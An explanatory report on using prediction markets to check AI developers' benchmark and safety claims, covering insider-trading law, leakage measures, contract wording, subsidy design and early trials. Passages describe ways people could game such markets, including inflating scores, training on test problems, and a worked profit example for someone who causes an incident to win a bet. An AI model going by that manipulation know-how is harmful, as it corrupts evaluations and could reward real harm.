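If Van Dyke held every contract until it paid, those figures imply an average purchase price of about 8 cents. Traders therefore still considered the operation very unlikely while one of its alleged planners was buying. A large insider profit is a sign that the price did not yet reflect the information when the insider bought. Insiders also have a reason to buy slowly and in small amounts, because their purchases can raise the price they pay for later ones.

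### Whose information it is

American law treats insider trading in shares and in commodities differently. Employees of a listed company owe a duty to its shareholders. An Anthropic employee who knew an important safety claim was false, and sold Anthropic shares before the truth came out, could be liable simply for breaching that duty. Commodity traders generally owe no such duty to the people they trade with. An oil company may sell oil futures because it knows its own output is about to rise, and futures markets exist partly to allow such trades.

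Since 2011, however, a CFTC rule modelled on securities law has banned misappropriation, which means trading on information in breach of a duty to its source. The complaint accuses Spagnuolo of misappropriating "confidential and valuable nonpublic information from his employer", according to Axios' *Google engineer charged in $1.2M Polymarket case* (2026). Under this theory, the person defrauded is the owner of the information, and the losses of other traders are secondary. Spagnuolo's lawyers therefore argue that the data was worth nothing to Google.

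A developer's consent could therefore matter legally. If OpenAI let its staff bet on launch dates, they would probably not be misappropriating anything, although an exchange could still forbid the bets.

The CFTC's rule covers an event contract only if the contract is a swap, a type of derivative. Prosecutors in the Van Dyke case argue that the contracts qualify because the event was "associated with a potential financial, economic, or commercial consequence". The defence calls the trades gambling. At a hearing in October, Judge Margaret Garnett asked Van Dyke's lawyers to consider Venezuela's oil wealth (Fisher, 2026, *Manhattan judge considers whether ex-special forces soldier's prediction market bet*). Garnett later left the question for the trial, and Inquisitr reports that it could decide three of the five charges. A separate law bans government employees from profiting from confidential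 government information.

Sidley's *Prediction Market Insider Trading Revisited* (2026) points out that the argument may be harder to make about search rankings, which seem to affect mainly Google's own revenue. Contracts on AI releases probably fall between the two cases. A major release can move the share prices of many companies, but it is less obvious that a two-point lead on Arena matters to the economy.

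Federal appeals courts have disagreed about contracts on sports. One read the word "event" in the definition of a swap broadly, and another rejected that reading, according to Manatt's *Ninth Circuit Ruling Casts Uncertainty Over Prediction Markets for Sports Event Contracts*. The Supreme Court may have to settle the matter.

Where a trade takes place is a further problem for prosecutors. Law360's *Prediction Market Case Will Test US Insider Trading Reach* describes Spagnuolo's case as harder for the government than that of a trader named Phillips, whose trades abroad required an American bank to pay $20 million at once. Polymarket's main platform is officially closed to Americans, so the same difficulty could arise with many bets on AI models.

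### Measuring informed trading

A prosecutor has to show what a particular trader knew. A researcher can start with an easier question, which is how much of a price change came before the public news. Nechepurenko (2026), in *ForesightFlow*, proposes an information leakage score:

leakage score = (price just before the news − opening price) ÷ (final payment − opening price)

A contract that opens at 20 cents, trades at 60 cents just before the news and pays $1 has a score of 0.5. If the contract were about a developer's claim and the news were an independent evaluation, a high score would roughly indicate early detection.

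The score depends heavily on when the news is taken to have come out. During the GPT-5 launch, Google's ranking contract rose from about 25 cents to about 80, and it later paid $1. With 25 cents as the starting price, the score would be 0.73 if Arena published its unadjusted ratings just after the rise and zero if it published them just before.

The same problem arises with a contract on whether American forces would enter Iran by 30 April 2026. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Deadline-Resolved Information Leakage on Documented Polymarket Insider Cases*, calculates a score of 0.113 when treating a special forces mission on 3 April as the news. But traders doubted that the mission counted as entering Iran, and the price fell almost to zero before the contract paid "yes" on 9 April. The score is −0.331 when measured an hour before settlement.

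Another difficulty is that the prices of contracts with a deadline tend to fall as time passes without the event, so a late launch can produce a negative score even if insiders were buying. Most documented insider cases involve such contracts.

*Information Leakage at Population Scale* (Nechepurenko, 2026) started with 12,708 Polymarket contracts on subjects where insiders plausibly trade, but produced a leakage score for only 88. Only 12 of those scores held up when the assumed time of the news changed slightly. The method could score only one of 32 contracts from publicly documented insider cases. That contract, on whether the US markets regulator would approve Bitcoin funds, scored 0.012, or almost no leakage. Vague wording was the most common reason for excluding the others.

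Another approach is to look for suspicious accounts. Mitts and Ofir did this by combining five features: the size of a bet compared with other people's, its size compared with the trader's usual bets, its profit, its timing, and how consistently the trader backed one side. They estimated anomalous profits of about $143 million on Polymarket from 2023 to early 2026. The flagged trades won 69.9% of the time, far more often than chance would predict, but this is not independent evidence of inside knowledge because profit was one of the features used to flag them.

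### A crowd or a small group?

Gomez-Cram and co-authors asked who makes Polymarket's prices accurate. According to *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (Nechepurenko, 2026), they kept each account's choice of events, trade sizes and times, but randomized whether it bought or sold, and repeated this 10,000 times. They counted an account as skilled if its real profit was higher than its profit in at least 95% of the random versions.

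By this test, 3.14% of 1.72 million accounts were skilled. Their trades predicted both the next price changes and the final outcomes. Together with professional dealers, they took more than 30% of all gains. Some accounts will pass such a test by luck, so Gomez-Cram and co-authors also checked whether skill lasted. Of the accounts that qualified on one set of events, 44% qualified again on another, compared with the roughly 5% expected from luck alone.

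The result suggests that a small minority of traders is responsible for much of the accuracy of prices, but it doesn't show that they have inside information. Someone who reads contract rules carefully, as Gu and colleagues' AI agent did with the oil reserve, could also pass the test. The test also leaves out accounts that traded on fewer than ten events, so it would miss an employee who opened an account to bet on a single launch.

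Gomez-Cram and co-authors looked for that kind of trader by searching for new accounts that made large, profitable bets on one event and then stopped trading. They flagged 1,950 accounts, three of which had traded on the Maduro raid. The profit of the largest of the three matched the figure in Van Dyke's indictment to the dollar. One match does not show how many of the other accounts belonged to insiders, and nobody has measured that.

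When insiders are rare, even an accurate filter can flag mostly innocent people. Suppose 1,000 of the 1.72 million accounts belong to insiders, and a filter catches 80% of those accounts but also wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It would flag 800 insider accounts and about 1,700 others, so about two-thirds of the flagged accounts would belong to innocent people.

### Should insiders be allowed to trade?

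The legal scholar Henry Manne argued in *Insider Trading and the Stock Market* (1966) that insiders' trades bring share prices closer to their true value. The economist Robin Hanson, who helped develop prediction markets, has similarly argued that if their purpose is to produce accurate prices, the people who know most should be able to trade.

A simplified version of a model by Lawrence Glosten and Paul Milgrom (1985) shows both the benefit and the cost. Suppose an event has an even chance of happening and a dealer trades one contract with each customer. A share a of the customers are insiders who know the outcome, and the rest buy or sell at random. If the event is going to happen, the chance that the next customer buys is a + (1 − a) ÷ 2. If it is not, the chance is (1 − a) ÷ 2. Bayes' rule then gives:

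chance of the event after one purchase = (1 + a) ÷ 2

If 10% of traders are insiders, one purchase raises the chance from 50% to 55%, and it reaches 88% once purchases outnumber sales by ten. Without insiders, orders would carry no information, and the price would stay at 50 cents.

But the dealer has to charge at least 55 cents for the first contract, and pay no more than 45 cents for one, to avoid losing money to insiders. An ordinary customer who buys at 55 cents gets something worth 50 on average. If some of these customers give up and the share of insiders rises to 40%, the dealer's prices move to 70 and 30 cents, which drives away more ordinary customers. Eventually there may be nobody left for the insiders to trade with. Contracts on AI models already have few traders, so they could reach that point sooner than contracts on an election.

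Insiders may also drive out people who produce independent evidence. Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz pointed out in 1980 that nobody would pay to gather information if prices already contained it. Traders in a thin market already have little reason to pay for an independent test of a model, and they would have even less if the developer's staff were likely to take the profit first.

Some insiders can influence the outcome as well as predict it. An engineer who has bet against a benchmark score could choose unfavourable settings for the next test, and a manager who has bet on a launch date could rush a safety review. Insiders can also be wrong, as the overoptimistic bets of Google's project teams showed.

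Those who would tolerate insider trading can reply that a ban mostly stops honest employees, because a dishonest one can trade through a friend. They can also point to Challenger, where the share price never reflected the engineers' doubts about the seals before the explosion. Nobody has compared similar markets with and without insiders, so it is hard to say which side is right about AI contracts.

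### The rules at the end of 2026

For now, exchanges and developers both ban insider trading. Grantham-Philips reports that Polymarket recently rewrote its rules to say that users cannot trade on an event if they might hold confidential information about it or could influence it. OpenAI and Google forbid employees to bet on confidential information, and The Information reports that more companies are extending their share-trading policies to cover prediction markets.

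Kalshi opened more than 200 investigations in 2025 and says it passed that number in the first three months of 2026, according to ABC News' *'Survival is at stake'* (2026). Its staff search social media and employment records for links between a bettor and an event. For elections, they also compare customers' names with public lists of paid campaign workers. With these checks, Kalshi could find an AI engineer who has a public profile, but would have difficulty finding the engineer's flatmate. On Polymarket, anyone can see the trades but not the traders' names.

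The CFTC has relied mainly on its 2011 rule. If courts decide that contracts on AI releases are not swaps, it will have much less power over them, and exchanges and employers will have to do more of the enforcement. State gambling laws may matter too. On 7 July 2026, a federal court in New York declined to stop the state from enforcing its gambling laws against sports contracts, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *SDNY Rejects Bid To Block States From Regulating Prediction Markets*. Kalshi's federal designation as a contract market did not by itself protect those contracts.

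### What a ban costs an auditor

A ban on insider trading now deprives an auditor of very little information, because the trades uncovered so far reveal launch dates rather than false claims. The loss would be greater for a contract on whether a published score is accurate. If only the developer's staff know about a problem, a market that excludes them cannot reflect it until an outsider finds it.

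Still, traders can detect some overstated claims without inside information. Traders in the replication markets had little more than the published papers and the plans for the new experiments, yet they doubted roughly half of the findings that later failed to replicate.

An insider's bet also gives an auditor very little to check. If a contract's price falls from 60 to 40 cents, an employee may have seen bad results, or a rival may be pushing the price down. A whistleblower, by contrast, can give the auditor the results.

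The blood-testing company Theranos was private, so sceptics could not easily bet against its claims. Two employees, Tyler Shultz and Erika Cheung, reported problems to regulators and spoke to *The Wall Street Journal*, which published its first investigation in October 2015. Federal inspectors then found serious deficiencies in the company's laboratory. Shultz's family reportedly spent more than $400,000 on lawyers because of his whistleblowing.

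American law offsets some of that risk when a company misleads investors. The Securities and Exchange Commission can pay a whistleblower 10% to 30% of the money it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million, and employers may not retaliate. An employee can therefore profit from exposing a fraud without taking money from less-informed traders. But cases can take years, and overstating a benchmark score by three points may not be illegal.

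Smaller exaggerations might come to light if developers let employees bet internally, as Google did, and showed the prices to an outside evaluator. The employer would have agreed to this use of its information, and no outside trader would lose money. Employees would need to be sure that managers could not see who had bet against the company's launch announcement. Google's experience also suggests that the prices would be too optimistic at first.

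## Writing a contract that tests the claim itself

Suppose a developer announces that its new model "scores 60% on benchmark B". The obvious contract, which pays $1 if the model gets 60% on benchmark B by the end of the year, might not test that claim, because the developer's own launch post could be enough to settle it. The price would then start near $1 whether or not the figure was right.

Polymarket's contract on whether any model would score 90% on FrontierMath in 2025 had a milder version of this flaw. According to Struct's *AI model scores 90 on FrontierMath benchmark in 2025*, Epoch AI was the primary resolution source, but "a consensus of credible reporting" could also decide the outcome. Reporters often have only the developer's figure to go on. A play-money contract, *Will any AI model score >80% on Epoch's Frontier Math Benchmark*, was stricter, requiring Epoch to report or acknowledge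 the score and counting only results on the full test.

A contract that tests the claim could read: "Pays $1 if evaluator E reports by 31 March that the model sold to customers on launch day, given one attempt per problem and at most 100,000 tokens for each, solved at least 56% of 400 unpublished problems from benchmark B." It also needs a rule for how it settles if the evaluator is refused access. If any of these terms is missing, the contract could settle without testing the claim.

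| Missing term | What could happen |
|---|---|
| Model version | E tests a later, stronger model, which reaches 60% although the original did not |
| Computing budget | E allows ten attempts per problem when the developer claimed 60% with one |
| Evaluator | The developer's own figure settles the contract |
| Fixed, unpublished problems | The developer trains on the problems, or E uses an easier set |
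| Date | The test never happens, and traders' money stays tied up |
| Tolerance | An accurate claim fails about half the time through bad luck |
| Rule for refused access | The exchange has to invent an outcome |

The tolerance is why the contract requires only 56% when the developer claimed 60%. A model that truly solves 60% of such problems would reach 56% on a set of 400 about 95% of the time, while one that truly solves 50% would do so only about 1% of the time. If those were the only possibilities, a price of 0.75 would imply a 78% chance that the claim was accurate. The 95% and 1% figures can be calculated from the size of the test, whereas in the earlier leaderboard example an observer had to guess how likely first place was if the claim was true. Small exaggerations would still often pass, because a model that truly solves 55% would reach the threshold more than a third of the time.

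It is harder to write a contract that allows for the developer refusing the evaluator access. Suppose traders think there is a 50% chance that the claim is accurate, and that the developer would admit the evaluator 90% of the time if it is accurate but only 40% of the time if it is not. If a refusal counts as "no", a $1 contract is worth 45 cents. If a refusal cancels all bets and traders get their money back, it is worth 69 cents, because developers are more likely to refuse when the claim is inaccurate. Neither price matches the traders' 50% estimate. A second contract on whether the evaluator gets access would help observers separate doubts about the claim from doubts about access. If the model is on sale, a better solution is for the evaluator to buy access like any other customer.

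The terms also have to stay fixed. *The Prediction Markets We Were Promised*, by Gensyn, a company that builds its own betting platform, criticizes Polymarket's power to "clarify" almost any part of a contract until it settles. Gensyn's *Overview of LMSR Market Design for Delphi* (2025) proposes that organizers commit to the evaluation program and data before trading opens, and use software that gives identical results on different hardware so that others can rerun the test. Outsiders could do this with a downloadable model, but they would need the developer's help to rerun a closed one.

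### Paying people to trade

A well-written contract may still attract little trading. Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything?* reports that about 90% of Kalshi's trading volume comes from sports. Three Kalshi contracts on whether AI would solve an open FrontierMath problem had drawn only $5,800 to $9,000 each when ClearMarket, a site that tracks exchanges' rules, recorded them.

Someone who wants the information can pay for it by subsidizing the market. The standard method is the logarithmic market scoring rule, which Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, describes as a scoring rule that many people share. Anyone may replace the current forecast with a better one, and is paid according to how much it improves on the last. In practice, a program sells "yes" and "no" shares and keeps track of a cost function:

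C = b × ln(e^(yes ÷ b) + e^(no ÷ b))

Here "yes" and "no" are the numbers of shares sold so far, ln is the natural logarithm, and b sets how much money it takes to move the price. A trader pays the difference between C after the trade and C before it. The price is:

price of "yes" = e^(yes ÷ b) ÷ (e^(yes ÷ b) + e^(no ÷ b))

With b = 10,000 and no shares sold, the price is 0.50. The table shows what a trader pays to raise the price, and what the trader can expect to earn if the new price is the true probability.

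| New price | "Yes" shares bought | Cost | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 2,007 | $1,054 | $50 |
| 0.70 | 8,473 | $5,108 | $823 |
| 0.90 | 21,972 | $16,094 | $3,681 |

The sponsor can lose at most b × ln 2, or $6,931, however many people trade. The actual loss depends only on the starting price, the final price and the outcome. If the final price is 0.80 and the event happens, the sponsor loses $4,700. If the event does not happen, the sponsor makes $9,163, because traders moved the price the wrong way.

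The subsidy can make a private test worthwhile. If the price is 0.50 and a test would make a trader 95% sure of the outcome, the expected profit is about $4,950, twice what Artificial Analysis paid to run its index on Kimi K3. Without a subsidy, a trader can earn that much only if enough other people are already trading. On exchanges with order books, accurate forecasters can also lose money by betting badly. Gu and colleagues cite a leaderboard on which every AI trading agent lost money, although several made more accurate forecasts than the market.

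Gensyn first used the logarithmic rule but later dropped it. According to Gensyn's *Building Delphi*, whoever funds such a market often loses money, which does not work for a platform with many small markets. An auditor who funds one, however, gets a forecast in return for the loss.

### Claims that may never be tested

The contract above works only if someone runs the test. With hundreds of claims and money for only a few tests, most bets would never settle. DARPA's SCORE programme had this problem when it wanted confidence scores for about 3,000 social science papers but could afford only about 250 replications. Liu, Gordon and colleagues (2020), in *Replication Markets*, describe a solution that they also propose for AI research. Organizers open a market on every claim, test a random selection, and cancel the bets on the rest.

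If each claim has a 5% chance of being tested, a trader's expected profit is a twentieth of what it would be if every claim were tested. The organizers therefore multiply gains and losses by 20, which restores the expected profit to that level. Someone who buys "no" at 40 cents gains $12 if a test refutes the claim, loses $8 if a test supports it, and gets the 40 cents back if there is no test.

Organizers would rather test the claims that traders doubt most, but if they always did so, a trader with a large bet on one claim could push its price down just to get it tested. Organizers can instead give each doubtful claim a 20% chance of being tested and each of the others a 2% chance, and multiply the payoffs by 5 and 50 respectively. A bet's expected value then doesn't depend on the claim's chance of being tested. Every claim must keep some chance of being tested, or traders would have no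 reason to price it honestly.

Scaled payoffs are risky for both the sponsor and traders. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) warns that small selection probabilities lead to large worst-case losses for the sponsor. With a 5% chance of selection, the maximum loss on a tested claim rises from $6,931 to $138,629, and a trader who moves the price from 0.50 to 0.55 risks about $21,000. Organizers can limit both risks by announcing that they will test exactly one of 20 claims. The sponsor then pays out on only one market, and traders can use the same money to back bets on all 20.

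Few people may trade, even for rewards. In SCORE's first round, 218 active traders made 1,729 trades on 300 claims, fewer than six trades per claim. Because results could take a year, Liu and colleagues also ran surveys with monthly prizes. They awarded these by estimating each person's accuracy from everyone's forecasts. The prizes increased participation, but the estimates could not be used to check whether the forecasts were right.

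### A conditional price is not a causal effect

Bets that are cancelled unless some condition holds can also mislead people who use them to make decisions. Suppose two contracts pay out if a model causes a serious accident within a year. The first refunds bettors unless outside reviewers tested the model before release, and the second refunds them if reviewers did. If the first trades at 3 cents and the second at 8 cents, the gap could exist even if outside testing prevents no accidents, because careful developers may be more likely both to invite reviewers and to build good safeguards.

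*Prediction Markets are Confounded* (Anders_H, 2015) is an early general statement of this problem. The blogger Dynomight compares it with research on vitamin D in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*. People with high vitamin D levels are about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, largely because they are also richer and healthier.

Dynomight argues that letting the prices make the decision does not solve the problem. In one example, traders buy contracts on two coins, and the organizers flip only the coin with the higher price and refund bets on the other. A trader is sure that coin A lands heads 60% of the time, and thinks there is a 59% chance that coin B always lands heads and a 41% chance that it always lands tails. Coin A is the better choice, but the trader may bid more for B, because if B always lands tails, other traders will probably find out and lower its price,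 and the trader will get a refund.

Hanson replied that prices will settle on whichever conditional probability wins bets, and that decision-makers should want that one. Another commenter objected that the coin argument fails once a trader's own bid is large enough to cause the flip. However, Hanson had warned in 2013 that such prices can be seriously distorted when decision-makers know things that traders do not. An auditor who picks claims by lottery avoids the dispute, because the choice does not depend on what anyone knows.

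### Contracts on safety claims

For a safety claim, the most practical contract pays according to what a named reviewer concludes. One contract could pay if METR agrees in its next published review that the risk from Anthropic's models is low, and another could pay if METR calls Anthropic's evidence adequate. METR has previously accepted a conclusion while criticizing the evidence for it, so the two prices could differ widely. The terms should also specify what happens if the developer blocks publication. The price of such a contract forecasts the reviewer's judgement, so it would not reveal a danger that the reviewer is likely to miss.

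A contract on whether a developer will file a serious incident report by 30 June is easy to settle, but it measures reporting as much as safety, because a developer that searches its records thoroughly will find more to report. A contract on what an outside auditor finds in a random sample of those records would be a better test, if the developer allowed the audit.

Bets on accidents also reward people who cause them, and a subsidy increases the reward. Suppose a market with b = 10,000 opens with the chance of an incident at 2%. Someone who plans to cause one could spend $22,824 on "yes" shares, raising the price to 0.90, and make a $38,067 profit. Limits on each trader's position would help only if the exchange could stop people from opening several accounts. A sponsor should therefore avoid subsidizing contracts on harm that a trader could bring about.

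Contracts on test results carry similar but smaller risks. A trader could bribe the evaluator or leak the unpublished problems, and a developer could publish an inflated score and bet against it. With b = 10,000 and a starting price of 0.50, nobody could make more than $6,931 from the subsidy. That amount is trivial for a large developer but might tempt an employee. The insider rules described earlier would also have to cover the evaluator's staff.

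### When to buy the test instead

An auditor should usually just pay for the test when checking a single claim that is cheap to test. If the test cost $2,437, adding a subsidized market could raise the total to $9,368, because settling the contract requires the same test. The test also shows which problems the model failed, while the market adds only an earlier estimate of whether the test will support the claim.

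A market is more useful when there are many claims and few tests. In the four replication projects, traders doubted 31 findings, and 28 of those failed to replicate. If the 31 had been chosen at random, about 16 would have failed. An auditor of AI claims could use prices to decide what to check first. Because traders missed nearly half of the failures, the auditor could also keep some tests for claims that traders don't doubt.

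The subsidies could then be small. Moonshot's results table for Kimi K3 covered 35 tests, and a market on each with b = 300 would cost at most $7,278 in total. A trader who moved one of those prices from 0.50 to 0.90 could expect a profit of only about $110, which is enough to interest someone who already has doubts but not enough to pay for a new test. A survey of experts might work nearly as well, as it did for the replication projects.

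An early estimate is most valuable when the test is slow. Epoch tested o3 four months after OpenAI announced the model's score, and customers and governments have to make decisions in the meantime. But an early estimate can be wrong, as it was for o3.

### Proposals and trials so far

Few people seem to have tried contracts like these on AI developers' claims. Liu and colleagues suggested markets on three increasingly strict questions about an AI paper: whether rerunning its code gives the same result, whether its method works on other data, and whether its main claims survive a new implementation on new data. They thought conference organizers could use the prices to decide which papers to check, but the markets they had run were on social science.

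In *Evidence Markets*, Hossain, Andrade and colleagues (2026) propose that traders supply the test questions as well as the bets. In a market on which model is better at some task, anyone could submit questions with answers, and the models' scores on those questions would decide the outcome. The market would pay people for useful questions even if they placed no bets. Questions that most models fail but at least one answers correctly would count the most. An AI model would screen out irrelevant, incorrect or duplicate questions, and traders could put up money to challenge its decisions.

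Traders might hold back questions that hurt their bets. To limit the benefit of doing so, Hossain and colleagues choose the winner by a lottery in which the better-scoring model has better odds. With two models, the odds depend on a setting τ (tau):

chance that A wins = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(A's score − B's score) ÷ τ))

If one trader holds 5% of the questions, τ must be 0.5 to guarantee that withholding them shifts the trader's forecast by no more than five percentage points. A model that scores 60% would then beat one that scores 50% only 55% of the time, so even a well-informed price would be weak evidence of which model was better. Observers could still read the scores directly. The proposal is theoretical, and it compares models rather than checking a developer's figure.

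Gensyn came closer to a trial in December 2025, when it launched Delphi, where people used the logarithmic rule to bet on which of several AI models would win a benchmark competition. Gensyn's *What is Delphi?* explains that they traded with test tokens and new results arrived while trading was open. In April 2026 the company relaunched Delphi as a general platform where anyone can create a market, according to The Block's *a16z crypto-backed Gensyn launches Delphi, an AI-settled information markets platform* (2026). AI models now settle the bets, and Gensyn says the test period showed that vague instructions were the easiest way to get a wrong settlement. Its descriptions of Delphi give no figures on how well prices predicted the winners. The closest example of a bet on a developer's own figure is still Manifold's play-money question about o3 and the held-out problems.
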